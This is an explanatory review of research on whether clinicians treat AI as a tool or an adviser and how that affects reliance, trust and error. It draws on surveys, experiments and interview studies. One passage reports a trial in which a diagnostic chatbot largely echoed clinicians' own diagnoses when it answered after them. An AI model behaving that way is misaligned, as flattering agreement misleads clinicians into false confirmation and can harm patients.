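# Do clinicians treat AI as a tool or as an adviser, and does it affect their performance?

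## What the question means

Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine covers software that warns that a patient is deteriorating, marks abnormalities on scans, summarises research or, more recently, holds a conversation about a case. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72% of physicians who answered the question about use had at least one AI application in their practice, up from 38% in 2023. The survey questioned 1,692 US physicians.

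Clinicians may treat AI as a tool, meaning an instrument that has no view of its own and produces readings for them to interpret. Or they may treat it as an adviser, meaning a source of opinions that they can question, trust or blame somewhat as they would a colleague. Researchers in medicine, psychology and human–computer interaction have tried to find out how clinicians treat AI and whether this makes them better or worse at their work.

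### One finding from four sources

Suppose a general practitioner (GP) learns in one of four ways that a 62-year-old man may have prostate cancer. A blood test shows a high level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that the prostate makes. Software that reads MRI scans outlines a region of the gland and gives it a high score. The GP types the man's history into a chatbot, which lists prostate cancer as the most likely diagnosis and gives reasons. Or a urologist looks through his notes and tells the GP, "I would worry about cancer." Assume that all four are right equally often.

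She will still treat the blood test and the urologist's opinion differently. With the test, she asks how often a PSA that high turns out to be harmless, remembers that infection and benign enlargement can also raise it, and perhaps orders a second sample. With the urologist, she asks what worried him, mentions last month's urinary infection and finds out whether he is still worried. She also knows that he tends to biopsy early. If she follows his advice and he is wrong, she will probably feel that he is partly responsible.

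A clinician could treat either the scan software or the chatbot as a tool or as an adviser. If she treats the scan software as a tool, its score is another test result, like a PSA, and she wants to know its false-positive rate and whether the scan was of good quality. If she treats it as an adviser, it is another reader of the same scan, and a conflict with the hospital's radiologist is a difference of opinion. Clinicians have made both comparisons. An intensive-care physician in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* likened AI to ultrasound, "but with more caution". A GP in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, a paper on melanoma detection, likened it to "another person in the room".

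Whether a clinician treats AI as a tool or as an adviser can change the probability she arrives at. Suppose a GP puts a man's chance of cancer at 30% before she sees the software's output, and the software flags 90% of men who have cancer and 20% of men who do not. If she treats a flag as an instrument reading, Bayes' rule gives 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 66%. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a different procedure, the "peer model", in which clinician and algorithm answer the same question and someone then has to balance the two answers, perhaps by adding the probabilities and rescaling them. If the software's own figure is 70% and the GP treats it as the opinion of an equal, she ends at 50%. Few doctors do either calculation in clinic, but the Bayesian one needs only the software's error rates, while the averaging depends on how much weight she gives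 the software's opinion, which is much harder to settle. *The Deception of Certainty* follows Grote and Berens in treating conflicts between clinician and algorithm as disagreements between peers, and takes up their question of how much weight the algorithm's diagnosis should get.

*Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a literature review, points out that two human doctors can explain their reasoning to each other and may find each other's errors. Some of the literature it reviews holds that an algorithm can never adequately justify its reasoning to a doctor. Chatbots complicate this view because they give reasons on request, although those reasons may not describe how they reached the answer.

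### The kinds of AI clinicians meet

Alerts and risk scores are the simplest kind of clinical AI. A warning or a number appears in the patient's record, such as a warning about a dangerous drug combination or a rising risk score for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). The clinician then acts on it or dismisses it.

Image readers, which analyse scans, slides or photographs of skin, dominate the market for regulated devices. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counted the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by 5 December 2025. He found evaluations of outcomes such as death or readmission for only three of them. Radiology accounts for 78% of the 1,357, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*. BioSpace's *How AI-enabled Software as Medical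 Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine* puts the total at more than 1,500 by April 2026. A radiologist who wants to treat her software as a well-understood instrument can therefore often look up its accuracy, but hardly ever its effect on patients.

Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer in ordinary language. Respondents to the AMA survey most often used AI for the sort of work chatbots do, with 39% using it to summarize research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024. Only 17% used it for help with diagnosis. Some newer systems offer suggestions without being asked. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an LLM did this while physicians were still gathering information in a simulated consultation.

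Agents carry out several steps towards a goal with less supervision. One might collect a patient's results, compare them with a guideline and draft the referral. In August 2026 the FDA, which regulates medical devices, published a discussion paper on generative AI, including agents. The paper raised the idea of a competency test inspired by how physicians are trained and evaluated. According to MedTech Dive, a trade publication, the models for it are exams, supervision and public reporting.

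In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) observe that a clinical AI system may serve as an assistant in one setting and as an expert colleague, a reference manual or an alarm in another. They warn that results from one role may not carry over to the next. A finding about sepsis alarms may therefore have little bearing on a chatbot that discusses a differential diagnosis.

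### Label, belief and behaviour

"Clinicians treat AI as an adviser" can refer to what a study or an organisation tells people the AI is (the label), what clinicians say about it in interviews or questionnaires (the stated belief), or what they do with its output when a patient is waiting (the behaviour). The AMA, for example, expands "AI" as "augmented intelligence", a label that presents the software as an extension of the doctor.

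Even within one project, what people call an AI can differ from how they use it. *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* is an interview study about software that reads heart ultrasound scans. One developer described the software as "a decision support tool" and another as "almost like getting an expert helper". The clinicians thought it should assist them without taking over their jobs. They said that when they managed patients, they relied on their own interpretation, whatever the AI report contained. But they had used the software only in clinical trials, and the study relies on their own account of what they did, which is weaker evidence than a record of their decisions.

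Labelling a suggestion does not establish what clinicians believe about it, because they may not notice or accept the label. The label can also be false. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions from a simulated system that the radiologists believed was a new AI product. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. But every radiologist got the same label, so the result cannot show whether they thought of the product as a colleague, or how they would have responded to the same suggestions from one.

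Clinicians' beliefs about AI also do not establish how they behave. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) gave their human teachers more credit than AI but turned to the AI more, because asking a teacher had social drawbacks. They were not clinicians, but a junior doctor on a night shift might likewise trust the consultant more and still ask the chatbot. Answers people give before using a system are an even less reliable guide to behaviour. In their review *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023), Steyvers and Kumar found that people's preferences in hypothetical scenarios depend heavily on how researchers frame them, whereas people who make repeated decisions with a system adjust to their own confidence, the system's expressed confidence and its performance.

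Behaviour is also an unreliable guide to what clinicians believe about AI. A doctor may accept an output because she is busy, or because it matches what she already thought. In *Why not both?* (2023), participants reported mostly following their own intuition in 29% of the trials in which they and the model agreed. Word choice can be misleading too. Students in *Out of sync* (2026) used more teammate and peer words about the AI agent that they found less helpful, and the researchers declined to conclude from word counts that anyone saw it as a teammate.

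Many experiments on reliance borrow the judge-advisor framework from the study of human advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes this framework, in which a "judge" receives input from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. Papers that cast an AI system as the advisor therefore call its output "AI advice", even if every participant thought of the system as a tool.

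### Trust, reliance and the ways reliance fails

Reliance is the behaviour of letting AI output change or settle one's decision, whereas trust is an attitude. Trust is usually defined, following Lee and See, as the expectation that an agent will help one reach one's goals when the situation is uncertain and one stands to lose something. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, show how researchers have confused the two. Two teams both reported results about "trust", but one, studying fake hotel reviews, defined it as the percentage of cases in which people went along with the machine's prediction, while the other, studying university admissions, measured it with a questionnaire. Scharowski and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally.

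The words "trust" and "reliance" also apply differently to tools and advisers. Scharowski and colleagues report one philosophical view that people can only rely on an object, because it cannot betray them, and that "trust" fits only where they attribute intent to the AI. A clinician who says she trusts her software may mean only that she relies on it, as she does on her stethoscope.

Crossing the correctness of the output with the clinician's response gives four outcomes. The examples use the man with the suspected prostate cancer.

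| | Clinician follows the output | Clinician rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance: the software flags a real cancer and the GP arranges a biopsy | Under-reliance: the software flags a real cancer and the GP dismisses it |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance: the software flags harmless tissue and the man has a needless biopsy | Appropriate self-reliance: the software flags harmless tissue and the GP sees that it is harmless |

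A clinician who always follows the software can look good on this table. If the software is right in 90 of 100 cases, she scores 90 and never under-relies, but she has not told good output from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adopts an earlier definition of appropriate reliance, which requires being able to tell the difference and acting on it. The review also shows that these ideas have a thin clinical basis, since 20 of the 22 experiments it examined used novices.

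"Follows" also needs a careful definition. To separate following from agreeing, an experimenter has to record the clinician's judgement before she sees the output, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains. Over-reliance in this stricter sense means abandoning a correct first answer for a wrong one. Much clinical reasoning also doesn't fit the table's cells. A GP who doubts the flag but repeats the PSA in six weeks has neither followed the flag nor rejected it. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) watched 25 physicians work through complex sepsis cases. They argue that pieces of AI information often shape the reasoning, for instance by bringing an alternative to mind, without anyone accepting or refusing a recommendation. The table is still useful for a yes-or-no finding on a scan, but it captures little of a half-hour exchange with a chatbot.

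Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself, is one cause of over-reliance. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes Mosier and colleagues' formal definition, which divides the resulting errors into two kinds. In an omission error, the system misses a problem and so does the person, as when the scan software marks nothing and the GP stops looking. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong prompt. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, the bias is reportedly strongest when a machine indicates that a case is normal. People can also over-rely without automation bias. For example, a GP might check the notes and press the chatbot for its reasons, then accept a fluent but wrong argument. She has searched for evidence, but she still belongs in the bottom left cell.

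### What people expect to follow from each view

The dispute predates today's clinical AI. J. C. R. Licklider, an early theorist of computing, imagined the computer as something like a colleague. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman wants designers to build "supertools" instead. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) lays out his case. He argues that describing AI as a teammate blurs who is responsible and encourages both automation bias and unreasonable aversion, while a tool leaves people in control and aware that they are. In the clinic, the hope is that a doctor will interpret a tool's reading critically because she knows that the tool has no judgement to contribute and that the decision is hers.

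One can also argue that treating AI as an adviser helps clinicians catch errors, because people question opinions far more readily than instrument readings. A GP who regards the chatbot as an adviser may ask what would count against its diagnosis, supply a fact it lacked, and disagree with it. If disagreement between physicians reveals errors, disagreement with a chatbot might too.

Each hope has a corresponding worry. Clinicians often accept a tool's output without question. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which they accepted wrong automated diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct decision support cut participants' prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. ECG printouts and drug alerts are among the most tool-like forms of clinical software, so these results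 are some evidence against Shneiderman's side. They don't refute it, because neither result compares people who saw the system as a tool with people who saw it otherwise.

Colleagues often accept each other's advice out of courtesy, because checking it can look like an accusation and juniors hesitate to contradict seniors. Whether clinicians extend this courtesy to an AI adviser depends on why people treat machines socially, and a doctor might feel free to be ruder to a chatbot than to a colleague. An AI adviser may also be too agreeable to be worth consulting. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of a chatbot as a first or second opinion, researchers checked a sample of 58 cases. The chatbot's output contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when it answered independently, and in 48% when it answered after the clinician. A GP who discusses a suspected diagnosis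 with such a system may therefore take its agreement as confirmation.

Both expectations could be true, since a tired doctor might accept a tool's reading and a careful one might question it. To distinguish them, an experimenter would have to give identical AI output to two groups of clinicians, presenting it as a tool's reading to one and an adviser's opinion to the other, and check that each group took it that way. The experimenter would also have to record the clinicians' judgements before and after they saw the output, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

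## Why people treat some machines as advisers

Telling clinicians that an AI system is a tool or an adviser is only one influence on how they see it, and perhaps a weak one. How the system communicates and what people already believe about computers also matter. Psychologists have studied these influences since the early 1990s, mostly with students and with adults from online panels. Few of the participants were clinicians, so the results may not apply to doctors.

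### From cues to expectations

Suppose the GP types her patient's history into a chatbot. It answers in full sentences, asks unprompted whether he has had a recent infection, and explains why it ranks cancer above benign enlargement. Until recently she met language, initiative and apparent reasoning almost entirely in people, so these cues make her think of people. A name or a voice would add to the effect. She also has beliefs about computers, for example that they don't get tired and that chatbots sometimes invent references. The cues and these beliefs together shape her expectations about whether the chatbot will have reasons if she asks for them, whether it might change its answer, and how often it will be wrong.

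The scan software offers her hardly any of these cues, so she will probably think of it as an instrument.

*Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (Nass, Moon and colleagues, 1995) reported from an experiment with 48 people that a minimal set of cues was enough to give a computer without AI a dominant or submissive personality, and that people responded to it as they would to a similar human personality. *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance* (Pak, 2012) found that human-like features on a decision aid for diabetes affected how much people trusted it and how well they performed.

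What a machine is called can affect what people expect of it before they use it. Shank, Bowen and colleagues (2021), in *Humans Are Perceived as Better, But Weaker, Than Artificial Intelligence*, asked 549 people for their impressions of 59 work roles, varying whether a human, a "computer system" or an "artificial intelligence" filled each one. People rated the AIs as less good than the humans or the computer systems, and the humans as weaker and less active than both kinds of machine. A hospital that renames its "decision support system" an "AI" may therefore change what staff expect of it.

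### Social rules without social beliefs

Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University proposed that people treat computers as social actors. On this view, people automatically apply the rules they have learned from dealing with each other whenever a machine gives them social cues. The researchers usually took an established finding about how people treat each other and repeated the experiment with a computer in place of one of the people.

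Researchers have found that people are polite to computers. They rated a computer's performance more positively when that computer asked them than when a different computer did, just as people are more positive about a lesson when the teacher asks them what they thought of it. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, add that people return favours to computers.

*Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) describes the experiment most relevant to the question of advisers. Fifty-six students imagined being stranded in a desert and ranked 12 items, such as a flashlight and a mirror, by how useful they would be for survival. Each student then discussed the items with a computer and made a final ranking. The computer reordered each student's initial ranking by the same rule (for example, it put the student's second item fifth), so every student faced the same amount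 of disagreement. The computer's comments were also the same for everyone.

The researchers told half the students that they belonged to the "blue team" along with the "blue computer", and the other half that they were individuals working with a "green computer". Separately, they told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the rest that their evaluation would depend only on their own work.

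Students who expected to be evaluated together with the computer felt more like part of a team, thought the computer's information was better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. The team name had no detectable effect on any of these. Nass and colleagues suggest a name might work only when it makes people feel they depend on each other. If so, calling hospital software a "colleague" might do less than telling doctors that the hospital will audit their results and the software's together.

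The result is weaker evidence for an adviser view than it first appears. People who are evaluated together with a computer have a practical reason to cooperate with it, whatever they think it is. The experiment also measured agreement with the computer but not the quality of the final rankings, so its results can't distinguish sensible influence from over-reliance. The paper concludes that a computer teammate has the same effects as a human one, but no student worked with a human, so the comparison relies on earlier studies of human teams.

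### Does saying thank you imply belief in a mind?

Nass and colleagues held that people behave as if computers deserve human treatment while knowing that computers do not. A GP who types "thank you" to a chatbot may simply be ending the chat the way she ends all her written exchanges.

If social behaviour towards machines were pure habit, set off by the words on the screen, people's beliefs about the source of those words should make no difference. Shechtman and Horowitz (2003) tested this in *Media Inequality in Conversation* with 130 students and the same desert problem. Every student received the same scripted replies from a computer, but the researchers told some of them that the replies came from a student in the next room.

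Believing they were talking to a person led students to write longer comments (35 words on average, against 28 for those who thought they were talking to a program) and to spend more time on them. These students also made 11.9 statements about the relationship, counting friendly, bossy, deferential and hostile ones, compared with 2.8 in the other group. Two coders, who were not told what each student believed, guessed it correctly from the transcripts 79% of the time.

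Roughly three-quarters of the social behaviour disappeared when students thought nobody was there. The rest might be habit, and some of it may be ordinary task talk, since the coders counted even remarks like "Agreed." Either way, politeness alone is poor evidence that someone believes a machine has a mind.

A lack of politeness also doesn't show that people ignore what a machine tells them. The students rated the supposed program and the supposed person as equally expert. A doctor could likewise be curt with a chatbot and still give its diagnosis as much weight as a colleague's. But the remarks that students made mainly to supposed people included "What do you think?", which is what one asks an adviser. People who believe they are using a program may therefore fail to ask for an opinion that would help them.

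The 2003 program gave canned replies, so students might treat a modern chatbot, which responds to what they write, more like a person. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) also cites later work suggesting that social responses to computers depend on how new the technology is, or develop with repeated exposure. The way a clinician treats a chatbot in the first week may therefore change with use.

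### When people attribute human traits

Anthropomorphism goes further than politeness because it means attributing human traits, intentions or feelings to the machine. The best-known account of when people do this is the three-factor theory in *On Seeing Human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007).

One theory starts from the premise that people know more about being human than about being anything else. When something unfamiliar behaves a little like a person, they think first of what they know about people, and they rely on it unless they have better knowledge to use. This is called elicited agent knowledge. A radiologist who knows how her software was tested can draw on that instead, but a GP using a chatbot for the first time may not have such knowledge.

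The other two factors are motives. Effectance motivation is the wish to understand and predict one's surroundings, and attributing intentions is a quick way to do so. When a chatbot's answer surprises the GP, she can explain it by thinking, "It's being cautious because he's 62." Sociality motivation is the wish for company, which makes people more likely to see human qualities in things when they have little human contact. A junior doctor alone on a night shift, using an unpredictable chatbot with no training in how it works, should therefore be more inclined to anthropomorphise it than a radiologist in a busy reading room. This prediction comes from a general theory rather than from research on doctors.

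Researchers disagree about how anthropomorphism relates to the social responses that Nass studied. Pauketat and colleagues treat anthropomorphism as intentional and the social responses as unconscious. Nass and Moon argue that anthropomorphism cannot explain their results. If they are right, interviews with clinicians will miss part of the effect, because people can't report a response they are unaware of.

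### Which kind of mind?

In an influential study, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) proposed that people judge minds on two dimensions: experience, which covers capacities such as hunger and pain, and agency, which covers capacities such as self-control and memory. Later researchers have argued for one dimension or three, but the distinction between feeling and thinking is useful here. An adviser has to be able to weigh evidence and hold a view, but doesn't have to feel anything. Asking only whether a clinician thinks a machine has a mind misses this distinction. A GP could credit a chatbot with a good deal of agency and no capacity to feel, and still argue with it about a diagnosis.

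Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, tested whether a short video could change what people attribute to LLMs. They divided 470 US adults with little or no knowledge of AI into four groups. The first watched a video that presented LLMs as machines that predict the next word. The second watched one that presented them as tools and gave tips for using them well. The third watched one that presented them as companions and included the line that talking to one is "like talking to a close friend". The fourth watched no video. The videos were all under five minutes long and shared a narrator, a visual style and some of the script.

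Everyone then rated how capable LLMs are of 40 things, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly). The researchers sorted these into "body" (hunger, fear, having intentions), "heart" (pride, telling right from wrong) and "mind" (remembering, considering choices). The table gives the average ratings.

| Video | All 40 capacities | Body | Heart | Mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.89 | 1.63 | 2.48 | 4.58 |
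| Machine | 2.80 | 1.46 | 2.40 | 4.54 |
| Tool | 2.90 | 1.57 | 2.58 | 4.55 |
| Companion | 3.37 | 2.00 | 3.05 | 5.05 |

Only the companion video made a reliable difference. It also raised ratings for the 35 capacities it never mentioned, from 2.66 to 3.05, so people were doing more than repeating what they had heard. But the shift was about half a point on a seven-point scale, and people who had just watched the companion video still mostly denied that LLMs feel anything.

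People who watched the tool video gave almost the same ratings as people who watched no video. Perhaps most of them already thought of LLMs as tools, or perhaps the video was too weak to change their minds. Even the people who saw no video rated the "mind" capacities above the middle of the scale, so calling an LLM a tool didn't stop people from crediting it with the sort of thinking an adviser needs. Chen and colleagues measured only what people said, and they caution that self-reports are weak evidence of how people use these systems.

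Pauketat and colleagues studied two beliefs that stories about AI tend to combine, that an AI is autonomous and that it is sentient. Autonomy is the capacity to govern oneself, and sentience is the capacity to sense and feel. In four preregistered experiments, 2,702 US adults read about Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations and searches for information. In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, and decided to read about wind instead of doing its maths. In the sentient version, it felt intense pleasure at the breeze. Other participants read that Corion could neither govern itself nor feel.

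When the description covered only one capacity, people made assumptions about the other. Reading that Corion was autonomous raised its sentience ratings by about 30 points on a 100-point scale, although the description did not mention feelings. Reading that it was sentient raised its autonomy ratings by about 37 points. These effects were small in the third and fourth experiments, where every participant learned about both capacities. People seem to guess about a machine's mind mainly when they haven't been told about it.

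Sentience had a somewhat larger average effect than autonomy across the researchers' measures (0.90 standard deviations against 0.70). It did more to make people see a mind in Corion, while autonomy more consistently made them see AI as a threat. Vendors may advertise clinical agents as autonomous, and a doctor who reads that an agent acts by itself might see more of a mind in it and also become warier of it.

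Neither project involved taking advice, so neither can show that people who see more of a mind in a machine rely on it more. *Social perception in Human-AI teams* (Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues, 2023) comes closer. In one study, people watched videos and imagined adding an AI to their team. In another, laboratory teams worked with an AI that a person was secretly operating. People's impressions of the AI's warmth and competence both affected how they received it, but competence was particularly important for whether they used its knowledge. A friendly manner may therefore make a clinical chatbot pleasant to consult without making doctors more likely to act on its answers.

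### Machines should be perfect, people needn't be

Clinicians' expectations of an AI should also affect how they respond when it makes a mistake. In *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust*, Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007) compared how trust develops between people with how it develops between people and automation. They accept that people often apply the norms of human relationships to intelligent machines, but argue that people still hold machines and human teammates to different standards.

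Their argument is that people expect a machine to be consistent and nearly perfect before it has done anything, but expect other people to make mistakes. A machine's mistake is therefore more noticeable and damages trust more than the same mistake by a human adviser, which is easy to excuse because people expected it. If people lose enough trust, they may stop using a machine that is still more accurate than they are.

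Suppose the GP thinks there is a 90% chance that the scan software works as advertised and misses 1 cancer in 100, and a 10% chance that it is faulty and misses 30 in 100. If it then misses a cancer, by Bayes' rule the chance that it is faulty rises from 10% to 77% (0.03 / 0.039), and its expected miss rate rises from about 4% to about 23%. If she was already confident that the urologist misses about 10 in 100, one miss by him barely changes her estimate. Given these prior beliefs, it is reasonable for her to react very differently to the same mistake. The beliefs themselves are partly reasonable, because software that misses a tumour will often miss it again on the same scan, whereas the urologist may have been tired.

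The standards for people and machines differ in kind as well as in how high they are. Trust in a person depends partly on goodwill, and each side knows that the other is forming a view of them. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (2023) points out that people's relationships with automation are not mutual in this way, and that a machine cannot feel guilty about letting someone down. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2021) states a related finding as a general rule: people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. A GP can forgive the urologist because he was trying to help, but she can judge the software only by its results.

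Researchers call the expectation that an automated system will perform flawlessly the "perfect automation schema". *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (2024) suggests that people commonly start with this expectation when they know nothing else about a system. It gives the example of ChatGPT, whose output many users trusted before they learned that it invented references. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), people often underestimate how reliable imperfect automation is, possibly because of this schema.

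The schema appears to contain two beliefs. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a questionnaire that measures high expectations of automation separately from the all-or-none belief that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. The two were only weakly related, and only the all-or-none belief predicted how much trust people lost after errors. The GP in the calculation above holds a version of that belief, since she thinks the software is either excellent or faulty. If she thought it might be anywhere in between, one miss would lower her trust less. Teaching clinicians that software has an ordinary error rate might therefore protect their trust after a mistake more than lowering their general expectations would.

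The evidence for a sharp division between machines and people is mixed. In two simulated process-control experiments, *The dynamics of trust* compared people who shared a task with automation and people who shared it with a human partner. In the first experiment, trust was related to how people divided up the work in the same way for both, but less strongly with a human partner. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, note that recent studies have contradicted the older evidence for the schema. They used a simulated medical X-ray task to compare support that they attributed to an AI, a human expert or a human novice. Separating the expert from the novice matters because a GP may expect far more of a consultant radiologist than of a first-year trainee, and possibly more than of an AI.

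The GP's reaction to a chatbot's mistakes is even harder to predict. She has reason to expect a fallible adviser because of the language it uses, but also a reliable machine because she knows it is a computer. If she thinks of it mainly as an adviser, she should forgive an occasional wrong diagnosis, as she would forgive the urologist. But she might stop using it for good after one invented reference if she expects it to be as reliable as a machine.

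## How clinicians describe the AI they use

When researchers ask clinicians about AI, most call it a tool, an aid or an assistant and want doctors to make the final decision. Some of them also describe consulting it much as they would a colleague. Most of the detailed interviews concern AI that reads images, issues alerts or recommends treatments, so they provide little evidence about chatbots.

### Comparisons with instruments

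For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, researchers surveyed 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care, at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta in 2025, and interviewed 11 about mock alerts. One physician among the 11 treated AI as a tool in the strict sense, comparing it to ultrasound, and thought it should be "an extension of our physical exam".

Other interviewees are harder to classify. A nurse called AI "an extra set of eyes", but added that humans still had to put the pieces together. An emergency physician wanted it to "reinforce what I already thought, or help me think in a new way", both of which a good colleague does.

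For *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools* (2025), Rai, Hurley and colleagues interviewed 20 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists and psychologists, about software that infers a patient's mental state from phones and wearable sensors. One clinician thought it could be "an additional piece of information". Eight said they would trust output that agreed with other sources they trusted, and six wanted it to fit their own beliefs and experience, which would limit what they could learn from it.

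### Comparisons with colleagues

The 30 clinicians in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* knew more about the AI they were discussing, and 25 had used or tried AI for skin imaging. All 30 look for melanoma, and 26 work in Australia or New Zealand. They were 17 dermatologists, six GPs and seven melanographers, who photograph patients' skin and screen it for suspicious lesions. The group described four roles for AI, which differ mainly in when the clinician looks at its output.

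Some clinicians looked at the AI's output while making up their minds, as one piece of information among many. A dermatologist called it "just another tool", though a harder one to interpret. Many preferred to decide first and then use AI as a "checker" or "validator". One melanographer called it "a reassuring little friend in clinic". In the few cases where experienced clinicians still couldn't decide, they asked AI for a second opinion, which one dermatologist likened to asking "a less expert colleague, perhaps". The fourth role was an expert guide that the clinician looks at before forming a view. Clinicians discussed this role mostly as a help or a danger to people with less experience.

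A clinician can see AI as both a tool and an adviser. The GP who said that having AI was like having another person in the room also called it "a useful tool for an intelligent doctor who knows its limitations". A clinician may treat the same software as a tool when a mole is obviously harmless and as an adviser when she is unsure.

The word "checker" makes AI sound like a second reader, who is useful partly because a disagreement can change the decision. But one melanographer said that AI mostly "confirms, more than changes, what I'm doing". A dermatologist said he would remove a lesion that AI called benign if he still had doubts, as he already did when a colleague disagreed with him. This may be good medicine, because removing a harmless mole does less damage than missing a melanoma. He compares AI to a colleague and is prepared to overrule both, so overruling AI doesn't show that a clinician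 sees it as a tool.

Göndöcs and Dörfler, in *AI in Medical Diagnosis*, suggest that younger dermatologists might think of AI as a peer, whereas the most experienced said they could see it as a resident (a doctor in specialist training) who assists them. Their poster doesn't give the number of dermatologists, so this difference still needs to be tested. They also write that clinicians need to know AI's error rates and to understand it as they would a peer with a diagnostic "style".

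In "Hello AI" (2019), Cai and colleagues reported that pathologists wanted to know an AI's habits and weak points as they would a colleague's. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues cite it in "Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate" (2023) when they say that clinicians need to understand a system's overall design and validation before they can trust it on a particular case. Wanting to know an AI's weak points doesn't in itself mean treating it as an adviser, because a GP also needs to know what can harmlessly raise the result of a PSA test, which is a tool. Wanting to know its habits is more like a GP wanting to know whether a urologist tends to biopsy early. But a test with a low threshold could also lead to early biopsies, so even this is only a hint about how clinicians see AI.

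### Ignoring, trusting and negotiating

Sivaraman and colleagues also watched 24 intensive-care clinicians make decisions with AI. They were 15 senior physicians, three physicians in specialist training and six advanced practice providers, all from one large academic hospital system in the eastern United States. Each clinician thought aloud while working through four sepsis cases on screen, taken from real patients' records. They had to decide whether to start, increase, reduce or leave unchanged two treatments, intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

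The clinicians treated the first patient without AI. For the other three, they saw recommendations from a model trained on the records of 18,143 patients. The first recommendation was text alone. The second came with a chart of the measurements that contributed most to the model's assessment of the patient. The third came with a chart showing scores for five possible treatments and how often clinicians had chosen each one in the past.

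The researchers picked moments when the model disagreed with what clinicians had most often done. Nobody knows which treatment was right in these cases, so the study can show whether AI influenced people but not whether it helped them. The researchers identified four patterns in the transcripts.

| Pattern | Clinicians | Decisions that AI influenced | What the clinicians did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | 0 of 21 | Kept to their own assessment |
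| Negotiate | 12 | 18 of 36 | Often adopted part of a recommendation, such as one treatment but not the other |
| Consider | 3 | 3 of 9 | Followed the recommendation when unsure and otherwise rejected it |
| Trust | 2 | 6 of 6 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

Half the clinicians negotiated with the model, weighing its recommendations against their own judgment. One agreed with it about vasopressors but would have tried fluids first and waited a couple of hours. Another was willing to use its figure for the exact amount of fluid because, on the big picture, "we both seem to be in agreement". Both sounded as if they were talking about a colleague. A physician in the "trust" group sounded more like someone reading a gauge when he learned that a higher score meant better outcomes and said, "Well then I'm gonna have to go with that."

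Seniority didn't explain the patterns. Both clinicians who always accepted something were senior physicians, but so were five of the seven who ignored the AI. One of the seven said the recommendation still made them question their decision more than they otherwise would have, although they stuck to it.

The negotiators gave the AI an average of 4.6 out of 7 for usefulness, while the other clinicians gave it 2.8. Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that the clinicians who found it most useful saw it as a source of "additional evidence". The phrase is the researchers' summary of how those 12 clinicians behaved, and some of them might not have described the AI that way.

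### Is "additional evidence" a tool or an adviser?

"Additional evidence" describes how a clinician uses the AI's output: she weighs it along with everything else she knows. The phrase leaves open whether she thinks of the AI as a tool or an adviser, because a PSA result and a urologist's opinion are both evidence.

In some ways the sepsis model was more like an adviser. It recommended a plan with several parts, and a clinician could accept some and reject others, as she might with a consultant's plan. Unlike a PSA test, which adds a new measurement, the model drew its conclusion from roughly the same information that clinicians had on their screens, as a colleague would after reading the chart.

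This affects how much weight the output deserves. Suppose a doctor leans towards vasopressors because the patient's blood pressure is falling, and then sees that the AI recommends them too. If the recommendation is based largely on the same falling blood pressure, she counts the blood pressure twice by treating the recommendation as separate evidence. The recommendation still adds some information, because the model has learned from thousands of other patients, but it adds less than an independent test would.

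In other ways the clinicians treated the model as a tool. It couldn't answer an objection or revise its plan, so they couldn't really negotiate with it and did the balancing themselves. Eleven also said it would help to examine the patient next. If the AI disagreed about fluids, one would "walk into the room, do a leg raise, do a ultrasound" to check whether more fluid would help. A GP does much the same when she repeats a PSA test to check the first result.

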